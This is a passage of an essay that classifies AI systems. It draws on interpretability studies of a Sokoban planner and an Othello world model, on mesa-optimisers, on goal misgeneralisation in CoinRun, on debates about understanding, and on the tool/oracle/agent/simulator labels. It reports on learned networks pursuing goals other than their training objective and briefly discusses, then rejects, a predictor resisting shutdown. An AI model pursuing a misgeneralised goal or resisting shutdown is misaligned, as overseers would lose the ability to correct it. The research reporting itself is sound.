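should make the network represent value *k* there. The researchers built levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. They added the weights for "never" along the short path, and those for the appropriate direction at the start of the long path. With these changes in the last layer, the player took the long path and solved the level in 98.8% of cases. Random weights of similar size achieved this in 27.8%. When the researchers tried to send a box by a longer route, they succeeded in 80.6% of cases, against 4.1% with random weights. The effect on boxes was weaker in the first layer, at 56.2% against 31.5%.

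These were simple levels that Bush and colleagues had designed for the purpose. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tried much harder levels and could redirect a box in a chosen direction 49.3% of the time. The figure was 82.5% when success meant redirecting the box in at least one of the three alternative directions. Many of the failures were pushes that would have got a box stuck. In most cases, the network also returned to a better plan once they stopped interfering, so it keeps working out its plan rather than following a fixed script.

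### How a route spreads across the board

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of this process to individual weights. Each layer stores 32 numbers, called channels, at every square, so the three layers have 96 channels. The team found that 59 of them directly represent future movement. In one of these path channels, for example, a high number at a square means that a box there will go right. The researchers could therefore read the plan without training a probe.

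The plan grows through small sets of weights called plan extension kernels. Suppose a box stands four squares to the left of a target in an open corridor. The network starts by activating a "right" channel at the box's square and at the square just before the target. At the next update, one kernel copies the activity one square further on from the box, and another copies it one square further back from the target. The two segments now meet, completing the route. The real network starts with somewhat longer segments. Other kernels turn corners, for example by passing activity from a "right" channel to a "down" channel. These kernels are weaker, so routes mostly go straight until something blocks them.

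Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The same kernels carry this activity back along a segment and erase the segment, which allows an alternative to form. If two complete routes lead away from a box in different directions, each suppresses the other, and only the one with slightly stronger activity remains active. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in such a level, both routes remained active.

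To check that the path channels matter, the researchers erased the memory that all 59 carry from one step to the next. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The researchers also strengthened the kernels by a factor of 1.4, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They found the main parts of this mechanism in four other networks they trained separately.

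The kernels also make it less clear that the network is "model-free". A kernel that extends a "right" route by one square encodes that pushing a box right moves it one square right. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a learned model of the game.

### What a sceptic can still deny

A sceptic could start with the distinction that Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) draw between having a plan and searching for one. A network has a plan if a simple probe can read its future actions and if changing what the probe reads changes those actions. A network searches if it generates several plans, predicts their outcomes, and selects the one with the highest value. The researchers found strong evidence of a plan but concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They could not find an internal estimate of how good each plan was, and the benefit of extra thinking time on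 a level was not clearly related to the number of positions that a standard search program had to examine.

The later work on path channels weakens this doubt, since it describes competing routes and a mechanism that chooses between them. But a route's activity is not a forecast of reward. Each step slightly reduces the network's reward in training, yet longer routes do not have weaker activity. The network tends to choose short routes because their two ends meet sooner. The sceptic can compare this to water running through a maze of pipes, which first reaches the outlet by the quickest path although nothing in the pipes considers a route.

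That comparison would also exclude breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that examines every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on until it reaches the goal. It finds a shortest route without scoring any route, and each of its steps is trivial. Anyone who counts such a hand-written program as a planner has no good reason to exclude the network on these grounds. The network also differs from the pipes. A pipe is tried only when water runs down it, whereas the network forms and erases routes before any box moves, and editing a route changes the later pushes.

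The claim that the network evaluates plans is more open to doubt. Bush and colleagues support it mainly with examples of arrows changing, which they themselves call suggestive. The network does reject routes that cannot work, through negative activity that spreads back from a wall, but it is much less clear that the network compares workable routes by their outcomes.

A sceptic can also deny that the network has a general ability to plan. Its kernels encode the movements of one game, and its memory has the same layout as the board. Guez and colleagues found that a recurrent network without this layout solved only 74% of ordinary levels, so the layout chosen by the network's designers was important, even though they built no planner. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence of planning in a network playing a version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network playing Sokoban, but they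 say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### An optimiser inside the trained network

A sceptic can accept that the network plans and still deny that it has a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms alignment researchers usually use to discuss this. It distinguishes being optimised for something from optimising for something. A training program is an optimiser because it searches for parameter values that do well on the training objective, and the paper calls it the base optimiser. An image classifier is the product of such a search, but it generally does no searching itself when it labels a picture. If a trained network does run an optimisation process, the paper calls it a mesa-optimiser. Its objective may differ from the one used in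 training.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* counts a system as an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or similar things for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented" within it. This mechanistic criterion is the same for every architecture. Stockfish meets it through its search and scoring. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* claims that the Sokoban network meets it too, and that this result settles whether mesa-optimisers that act in an environment exist.

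Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, considers the definition a promising start but objects that "explicitly represented" is unclear, since it is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. He also points out that the definition doesn't distinguish planners such as people from local optimisers such as the usual training procedure, which makes one small improvement after another.

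The Sokoban network illustrates his objection. No one has found a number in it that represents the value of having all the boxes on targets. Some channels mark where the targets are, and the weights start routes from those marks. One researcher could call this an explicit objective because the marks determine where the routes lead, while another could say that the objective exists only in how the parts work together. The two might agree about every weight in the network and still disagree about whether it is a mesa-optimiser.

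Ngo proposes six abilities instead, and treats each as a matter of degree. The last column below applies them to the Sokoban network.

| Ability | What it involves | The Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that one is part of the world and affects it | Represents the player's future path and its effects on boxes, but there is no evidence of more |
| Planning | Considering many possible courses of action, including long ones | Considerable within a level, with some plans about 50 steps long |
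| Consequentialism | Choosing plans by the value of their outcomes | Partial, since routes must lead to targets but no estimate of a plan's value is known |
| Scale | Sensitivity to effects that are distant or far in the future | Confined to one level of a game |
| Coherence | Being unified in carrying out the plan judged best | Fairly high, since rival routes suppress one another |
| Flexibility | Adapting plans as circumstances change | Handles new levels, and revises its plans when walls appear or disappear |

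This profile is easier to defend than a verdict on whether the network is an optimiser, although words such as "considering" and "value" still need interpretation. It also shows the network's limits. The network can plan for a new arrangement of walls, but if boxes began to move two squares at a time, its frozen kernels would presumably still extend every route by one square.

### The coin at the end of the level

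A network's training objective can be a misleading guide to its goal, although using it would be much simpler. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network still steered the character skilfully past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end.

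Collecting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not determine which of the two the network would learn to do. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that a small change to the levels prevented the failure. With the same reward rule but coins spread over the last 20% of each training level, the network learned to collect them wherever they were.

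This kind of failure can be hard to detect from success rates. In another replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained network collected the coin in 59.13% of levels with random placement, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained network did not seek out the coin and would keep moving right past it, so the small difference may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Without the baseline, its success rate might suggest that it had partly learned to seek coins.

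Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, but the CoinRun experiments do not establish that the network learned a goal. They do show that the training objective does not determine what a network learns. As with the object in the empty room, a network whose goal is to reach the end will behave much like one that has learned to keep moving right, unless the route leads left for a while. For the Sokoban network, by contrast, there is direct evidence that plans start from the targets as well as from the boxes.

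### Sorting agents by what they learned

Russell and Norvig's types can still apply to these cases if they describe the procedure a system uses when it runs, regardless of what produced that procedure. A goal-based agent is then one that uses information about where its actions lead to choose actions that bring about some outcome. A robot with a hand-written planner meets this condition, and the Sokoban network seems to meet it within its game. Whether the CoinRun network meets it is unknown. Only the learning type still depends on design, because it concerns the arrangement that changes the network, and an engineer can inspect that arrangement.

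The other classifications need more changes. Wooldridge and Jennings's definition of deliberative agents would have to drop its requirement for symbols. Otherwise the Sokoban network counts as reactive, like robots designed to work without planning. Franklin and Graesser's list of control mechanisms would have to be split into separate lists for what a mechanism is made of, how it came about and what it does.

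With these changes, two systems of identical design can belong to different types. Bush and colleagues examined saved copies of their network from the first 50 million steps of training, all with the same architecture and reward. Copies in which probes could decode the plan accurately also tended to gain more from extra thinking time, while the less developed copies gained little. Any classification by design must put all these copies in the same type, although the later ones plan and the earliest apparently do not.

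Classifying systems by the procedure they learned is also much more work than classifying them by design. The Sokoban network has only about 1.29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, yet after several years of research 21 of its 96 channels still have no clear interpretation. Most trained systems would have to be listed as "type unknown". A system's design is still useful evidence because it limits what training can produce. For example, a network with no memory cannot carry a half-finished plan from one move to the next.

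## A network that tracks an Othello board: what counts as understanding

The Sokoban network received a picture of the board before every move, but a basic language model receives only a sequence of symbols. Some philosophers and linguists argue that nothing can come to understand what symbols are about just by processing them, however good its answers are.

### The man in the Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), by the philosopher John Searle, contains the best-known argument of this kind. Searle imagines sitting alone in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass him notes in Chinese, which he can't read. He tells the characters apart by their shapes and follows the rules to work out which characters to send back. The rules are so good that his replies could pass for a native speaker's. Searle is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and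 he understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

According to the systems reply, the whole system of man, rule book and notes understands Chinese, and the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

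A person can carry out a process without having the abilities that the process has. Someone who memorised Stockfish's code and worked through it by hand would produce strong chess moves, even if he didn't know they were chess moves. So in Searle's Chinese room, the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show whether the system he has memorised understands it. The systems reply's only evidence that it does is the quality of the answers.

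Searle's argument applies to every program, whether the rule book is a stored list of replies, like Block's lookup table, or a procedure that keeps track of what the conversation is about. Connecting the room to a robot's camera wouldn't change his conclusion, because the images would reach the man as more symbols. No discovery about how a program works could refute him, since he thinks understanding depends on causal powers that brains have and that no program has just by being a program.

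### Learning from form alone

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make the narrower claim that a system trained only on the form of language, such as marks on a page, cannot learn its meaning. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to convey, which is usually about something outside language. Their reason is that the system's data contain only the expressions, not what speakers use them to convey.

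Their example is a very intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It listens to two stranded people exchanging messages and learns which words tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. Its small talk is convincing, but then the other person reports that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice.

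The story combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about meaning. The prediction has held up poorly, since language models now give usable answers to many unfamiliar requests. Bender and Koller could reply that the models' training text includes far more about bears than two islanders would mention. The claim about meaning also covers fewer systems than it did, because Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn some meaning from data that include more than form, such as pictures with captions. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use "language model" for systems that may also process images and tool commands.

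The claim still raises the question of whether a network given only a record of events can learn anything about the situation that produced the record. Researchers can test this on a small scale.

### Predicting legal moves

Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. A player places a disc so that it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are full, but working out the colour of each disc takes some calculation because one move can flip discs in several directions.

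Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 symbols, one for each square that is empty at the start. The researchers gave it no information about the rules, the board, or which squares are adjacent. Its only task was to predict the next symbol. They trained one version on championship games, from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

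They then tested the networks on new games. The top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the network trained on random games, 5.17% for the network trained on championship games, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

To check that the network had not simply memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with a disc on C5, a quarter of all possible games. On those games, the copy's top prediction was an illegal move 0.02% of the time.

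### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the network by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activity after a given layer. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activity, misclassified at least 20% of squares. Probes with one extra layer of processing misclassified 1.7% at the seventh layer of the network trained on random games.

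A more powerful probe might compute the board state itself, so the researchers ran the same probes on a network with random weights. The error rate stayed above 25%. Most of the computation that identifies the colours must therefore happen in the trained network.

They then edited the activity to see whether the network used this information. Suppose the probe classifies the disc on E6 as white. The researchers calculated which small changes to the activity would make the probe classify it as black, and repeatedly applied

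*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*

where *x* is the list of numbers that make up the activity, *L* is a measure of how far the probe's output is from the desired board, and α sets the size of each change. They had to repeat the edit in later layers, because those layers also draw on earlier activity that still carries the original board.

If the network uses the board, it should now predict the moves that are legal with a black disc on E6. Li and colleagues counted the legal moves on the edited board. If there were eight, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted one error for each illegal move among them and one for each legal move missing. One wrong choice therefore counts as two errors. Over 1,000 edited boards, the average was 0.12 errors, or about one wrong choice in every 17 boards. The network's predictions from before the edits averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the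 same edited boards.

In another 1,000 cases, the edited boards could not arise in any legal game, so the network can't have learned the right moves for them from examples. The average fell to 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for the original predictions.

Kenneth Li compares the network to a crow that listens outside the window while two friends call out their Othello moves. After many games, the crow starts calling out legal moves itself. The friends find two kinds of seed on its perch, laid out like the discs on their board. They rearrange the seeds, and the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

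### Mine and yours

The failure of linear probes was puzzling because networks often store information in a form that such probes can read. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the probes had failed because of the choice of categories. Linear probes for black, white and empty classified at most about 75% of squares correctly. Accuracy rose to 99.6% when the categories were "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is.

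The network represents each disc as "mine" or "yours", and "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. A linear probe can't reverse its output on alternate turns, so it can't recover the colours even though the network has the information. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose different categories from the network's.

The finding also made editing simpler, because the researchers could add a linear probe's weights, which form a direction, to the network's activity, as in the Sokoban experiments. Adding the "mine" direction for a square changed the network's predictions as if the disc there had been flipped, with an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the "empty" direction changed them as if nobody had played the disc, with an average of 0.02 errors. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the research to several other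 language models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that these models formed strikingly similar representations of the board despite their different architectures.

These experiments show that, at small scale, a network can learn to reconstruct a hidden situation from a record of symbols alone. This is evidence against the idea that networks trained on form learn only which symbols tend to go together. Bender and Koller can still hold to their strict claim and deny that the network has learned what the symbols mean. The moves completely determine the board, which no message does for the location of a bear, and nothing in the network connects "E6" to a square on a physical board.

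Beckmann and Queloz discuss another objection, that a network doesn't necessarily understand the board just because a probe can detect it. A climate model may contain no variable for jet streams, yet someone with the right background knowledge could train a classifier to find them in its output, and we wouldn't say that the model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that a simple probe can read the board from the network's activations, that the probe directions for neighbouring squares lie near one another, and that editing the network's representation of the board changes its predictions.

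The reply about neighbouring squares is the weakest, and Beckmann and Queloz add caveats to it. They have not tested whether the network uses this arrangement, and Li and colleagues found a fainter version of it in a random network. Editing is much better evidence that the network uses its representation of the board. But the climate model would pass a similar test, because changing the winds in a simulated jet stream would change the forecast. If the climate model doesn't understand the weather, then having and using an accurate representation is not enough for understanding.

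### What a network carries over to new tasks

A person who understands Othello can answer new questions about it, such as who has more discs along the edge. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test. A learner with too few examples has to guess about the remaining cases, and its tendency to guess one way rather than another is called its inductive bias. If a network has learned about boards, it should tend to treat two games alike when they lead to the same board.

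For Othello, the researchers labelled each board 0 or 1 by coin toss. They trained the network a little further on 100 labelled sequences of moves, then recorded its labels for other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and calculated two scores. The first measures whether the network gives the same label to different sequences that produce the same board, and the second measures whether it treats different boards differently. Each runs from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one. Both scores are needed, because a network that labelled everything 1 would be perfectly consistent about identical boards without distinguishing different ones.

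A transformer trained on Othello games had a legal move as its top prediction 99.9% of the time. It scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no earlier Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84 when trained on the same labels. Learning to predict moves made all five types of network in the study worse at telling different boards apart.

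Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal next moves. The transformer scored 0.46 for telling apart boards with the same legal moves, and 0.63 for boards with different ones. The researchers also trained a network to output the whole board. Its incorrect boards often had the same legal moves as the real ones. This makes sense because training rewards a network for distinguishing boards only as far as this helps it predict moves.

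The score for treating identical boards alike is clearer evidence than the lower score for different boards. A network that used only the board would score 1 on identical boards, so 0.70 is a real failure. The score for different boards is harder to interpret because coin tosses give unrelated labels to boards that differ by a single disc. A learner with an accurate picture of the board might reasonably expect similar boards to have similar labels, which would lower its score. This expectation might also explain part of the grouping by legal moves, since boards with the same legal moves are probably more alike than average.

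The study's results are more favourable for less arbitrary tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to determine which colour has more discs, whether black has more in the top half of the board than in the bottom half, and whether black has more along the edges.

| Question about the board | Transformer with no Othello training | Transformer trained on Othello games |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
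| Top half against bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Edge squares | 96.7% | 99.6% |

So the network does carry over something useful about the board. Vafa and colleagues emphasise that network types that scored better on the coin-toss test also tended to do better on these tasks, but they compared only five types.

Probes and edits show what a finished network contains and uses for its original task. In the coin-toss test, Vafa and colleagues instead treat the network as a learning algorithm and examine how it behaves after more training. A network may contain an accurate board and still learn a new task without using it, because further training changes whichever weights reduce the error fastest.

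### Predicting orbits without forces

The same study includes an example from physics. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be from the geometry of their orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained those orbits by a force that also explained much else. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to do Kepler's task. Its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, including in solar systems outside its training data.

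They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger experiment with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The correct formula is

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of the network's predictions. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't even depend on distance. When the researchers replaced the network with a simple method that received the true masses and positions, the program found Newton's law every time.

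A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so even a perfect physicist couldn't calculate the force on it from its positions alone. Vafa and colleagues largely avoided this problem by including two true forces from each test orbit in the training data, which leaves distance as the only thing that varies. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion does reveal how the masses compare, and it did no better. The result is therefore good evidence that predicting one quantity accurately doesn't require the concepts a physicist would use. The theorems about competent agents and world models are consistent with this, because they assume success across many goals or many changes to the environment.

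Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did poorly on a smaller version of the test. They received 450 positions and ten force values for each of five solar systems, without being told that the values were forces. These models certainly had Newton's law in their training text, so they failed to recognise that it applied. We can't conclude much more than that, because the test was too small and the models are now too old.

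### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from a view common among philosophers, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They distinguish three tiers of understanding by what the system connects, and do not think there is a single answer to whether a language model understands.

A model has conceptual understanding of a thing if it connects the thing's different appearances through one internal representation, which researchers call a feature. For example, a text might call the Golden Gate Bridge by its name, describe it as San Francisco's orange bridge, or mention it in another language, and a model that understands the bridge would represent all of these with the same feature.

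The main evidence comes from a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet by Anthropic researchers. A model can store more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, so the researchers trained a second network to separate them. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in text in several languages, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was shown or mentioned. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore affects what the model writes, though such an extreme setting shows less about the feature's normal role than a small change would.

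State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts. Some facts are fixed, such as the Golden Gate Bridge being in San Francisco. In a transformer, certain layers can store such a fact as weights that turn activity for "Golden Gate Bridge" into activity for "in San Francisco". Beckmann and Queloz cite experiments that intervened on these layers and confirmed their role in recall. Other facts change while the model is running. Beckmann and Queloz's example is the Othello network, which has to revise its representation of the board after every move.

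Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. The evidence for it in networks includes grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later suddenly begins to get new ones right. Measures of the network's complexity typically fall as this happens, which suggests that the network has replaced a long list of memorised answers with a compact procedure.

The best-known example is a small network that Neel Nanda and others trained on addition with a fixed cycle of 113 numbers, where counting starts again at 0 after 112, as hours do after 12. The network could have memorised all 12,769 sums. They found instead that it represents each number as an angle and combines the angles using identities such as

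cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

Angles start over after a full turn, so the same procedure gives the right answer for every pair. The Sokoban network's kernels seem to belong in this tier too, because one small set of weights extends a route anywhere on the board.

It is less clear that the Othello network has principled understanding of the rule for flipping discs. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) concluded that the network's internal computation consists of many separate rules of thumb. A network that works this way can track the board almost perfectly without having one procedure that matches the rule a person learns. The tiers let us credit the network with one kind of understanding but not another.

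### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz also claim that human understanding is more unified than a language model's. A model can run memorised fragments, rules of thumb and compact procedures in parallel, and learning a better method doesn't necessarily remove the worse ones. They recommend asking which mechanisms produce a particular answer, since the same model may use a general rule for one question and a shallow correlation for the next.

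Nanda and colleagues checked the earliest layer at which the Othello network had the whole board correct, and the earliest at which it had all the legal moves correct. From around the middle of the game, it sometimes had the moves correct before the board, though one would expect it to work out the board first. This became more common towards the end. When few squares are empty, most of them are likely to be legal moves, so the network may be able to find the moves with a shortcut.

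Beckmann and Queloz suggest that the network may switch between tracking the board and using shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues' other results fit better with the network doing both at once. When they edited the network's representation of the board in 1,000 positions from late in the game, its predictions still changed almost as they should, with an average of 0.11 errors. So the represented board still influences the predicted moves even when a shortcut might have been enough.

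People also use several methods for the same task, so their contrast with networks is easy to exaggerate. Most adults remember that seven eights are 56 and could also work it out by adding, and many have a rule of thumb for checking the last digit. People are arguably more unified because they can notice when two methods disagree and decide which to trust. This difference is in how the mechanisms interact, and researchers could look for the same kind of checking in a network. Having several mechanisms doesn't by itself count against understanding, but it makes a good score on one set of questions a poorer guide to performance on others.

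### Potemkin understanding

Schools routinely rely on this kind of inference. When a pupil correctly defines a haiku, the teacher assumes that the pupil can also recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that the inference works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the misunderstanding.

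To make this precise, they describe an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every possible example as valid or invalid. There is one correct interpretation, *f*\*, and a set *F*ₕ of all the interpretations that people have. A small set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if, for every *f* in *F*ₕ,

*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in *S* implies *f* = *f*\*

Any person who answers every keystone question correctly has the correct interpretation. A language model may have an interpretation outside *F*ₕ, in which case it can answer all the keystone questions correctly and still get others wrong in a pattern that no person would produce. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages said to have been built to impress Catherine the Great.

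"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, with a correct definition taken as the initial sign of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still misjudged whether an example fitted it just over a quarter of the time, and failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

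One objection is that giving a definition is a poor test of understanding even for people, since a pupil can learn one by heart. The researchers therefore also required a model to judge several examples correctly before they credited it with the concept. Models that met this requirement did only modestly better on further examples.

A larger gap is that the researchers didn't measure how often people who can define these concepts fail the same tasks. They argue from examples that people would not make such mistakes, which is convincing for rhymes but less so for constructing games with particular mathematical properties. In an automated version of the test, a model writes a question, answers it and grades the answer. Here too, any unexpected grade counts as a misunderstanding, even if it was a slip that people also make. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates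 are a poor guide to those of current models.

The argument about exams doesn't depend on those rates. Whether a set of questions is a keystone depends on *F*ₕ, the errors that people make, so an exam that works for people may not work for a language model. A rule-based haiku checker would need different questions again, perhaps using words missing from its syllable dictionary. If a system's errors could follow any pattern, as in a lookup table with some entries changed at random, only a test of every entry would be enough. The short test is therefore specific to a kind of system, but the definition of understanding in this argument is the same for all of them, because having the correct interpretation means labelling every example correctly.

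### A program, a transformer and a person

Most of the criteria can be split into a requirement that applies to any system and a method or condition that suits only some.

| Criterion | Applies unchanged to all three | Names features of some systems |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Correct answers are not enough | The unspecified causal powers of brains |
| Bender and Koller | Connecting words with what speakers convey | Training on form, which a hand-written program never had |
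| Tracking the board | An internal state that matches the situation and controls the output | Linear probes and directions of activity |
| Carrying over | Using the same information for new tasks | Further training, which requires a system that learns |
| Three tiers | Connecting appearances, facts and rules | Features, layers and learned circuits |
| Potemkin test | Applying the concept correctly in every case | Questions chosen to expose human errors |

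A short hand-written Othello program can store the board as a list, update it after each move and print the legal moves. It tracks the board perfectly, and editing the list changes its output. Beckmann and Queloz observe that a conventional program might store neighbouring squares in unrelated places in memory, so it could lack the spatial arrangement they found in the network. If the definition of understanding required that arrangement, such a program would understand the board less well than a network that makes mistakes. It makes more sense to treat the arrangement, and readability by linear probes, as evidence about networks, because nobody wrote down how they work.

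The program does worst at carrying over what it has to a new task. It can't learn to say which colour has more discs, although a programmer could add this in one line because the program already stores the board. Whether that counts in the program's favour depends on whether we assess the program alone or together with its programmer, the same choice that arose for the thermostat and its designer. The transformer can learn the new task from examples, helped by its earlier training, while a person usually needs only to hear the question.

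Someone who had just learned Othello would make far more illegal moves than the network if she had to play without seeing the board. But she could explain why a move was illegal, or play on a ten-by-ten board, whereas the network has no symbols for the extra squares. A single definition of understanding can cover both, but we can't use it to rank them until we decide how to weigh her wider abilities against the network's accuracy.

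## A language model that can write as any character: tool, oracle or agent

The Othello network learned only from records of Othello games. A large language model learns by the same kind of prediction, but from novels, news, computer code and forum arguments, so it can continue a speech by a saint or a murderer. This makes it hard to classify by the job it does, which is how many writers on advanced AI classified machines before such models existed.

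### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts powerful AI systems into four types, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 15* calls "castes". An oracle only answers questions. SuperSummary's study guide describes genies as systems that execute commands and sovereigns as autonomous agents. A tool is closer to ordinary software.

Unlike textbook agent types, which describe the program a machine runs, Bostrom's types describe what people let the machine do. The same planning program for a city's power stations could serve as any of Bostrom's types. As an oracle, it would answer the engineers' questions about which stations to run tomorrow. As a genie, it would start the stations when the engineers told it to. As a sovereign, it would run the grid for years without asking for permission.

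The best-known example of a tool is Google Maps, which Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, used in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and the driver can change the settings or ignore the advice. Karnofsky wrote that tools and agents both calculate which action would do best on some measure, but a tool reports the result to the user, while an agent carries out the action. He thought that saying a tool "wants" something was a category error, and that advanced AI could work as a tool and be much safer as a result.

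His distinction assumes that programmers can separate the calculating step from the step that follows. Bostrom also worried that a powerful search inside a tool might find dangerous plans that nobody asked for.

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people will turn tools into agents anyway. Drivers want to arrive, not to read directions. Human approval also takes time. If it takes up a share *h* of each decision, faster software can speed up the whole process by at most

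1/*h*

so a trading firm whose staff account for half the delay can never do better than double its speed. Gwern adds that agents should also be more intelligent, because choosing which data to study and how long to think are themselves actions. An agent could always restrict itself to giving answers, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

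The economic argument has held up well, since companies have built many products that let language models act. But both arguments are about what people will build and what will perform best, so neither is a reason to think that Google Maps already has a goal.

### Why each label only half fits

A base model is a language model that has been through prediction training and nothing else. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives a probability for every possible next token. To produce text, ordinary software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole continuation is therefore

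P(*w*₁ … *w*ₙ | prompt) = P(*w*₁ | prompt) × P(*w*₂ | prompt, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | prompt, *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁)

In the 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous author Janus argues that older labels such as tool, oracle and agent are each misleading for a language model that can write as any character.

The word "agent" fits much of the text that the model writes. Given a scene about a smuggler, the model may work out whom to bribe and how to get a visa. But it would continue a scene about the customs officer just as readily. Someone could still call the model an agent whose only goal is to predict text. We would then expect it to steer conversations towards predictable subjects and to resist being switched off, because it can predict nothing while it is off. Janus sees no reason to expect this. People have already written the text used in prediction training, so the model's guesses never affect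 what comes next, and no training step rewards it for influencing anything.

Training rewards the model for likely continuations, which are true only when people tend to write the truth. The model contains a great deal of information, and people often use it as an oracle, but the most likely text after a question may be a common mistake or another question. Treating the model as an oracle can also lead people to underestimate it, since a wrong answer may only mean that the prompt looked like the start of a document full of wrong answers.

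The term "genie" has a similar problem, because a pure predictor treats a command as just the beginning of a document. This behavior can persist after a lot of further training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from Claude Opus 4.6. When given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation, the model continued as if the request were a line in a file of computer code instead of writing a poem.

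"Tool" fits how people use the model to draft letters, but the model differs from a tool such as Google Maps, which has a particular task and a step that scores routes. A base model's only task is prediction, and its designers wrote no separate steps for choosing an action and reporting it.

Janus calls the model a "simulator" and the things in its text "simulacra". The simulator is a rule for continuing text. It resembles the rule of the Game of Life, which does not play chess, although a pattern of cells that follows it can. Janus also compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern how a student answers an exam but are not at fault if the answers are wrong.

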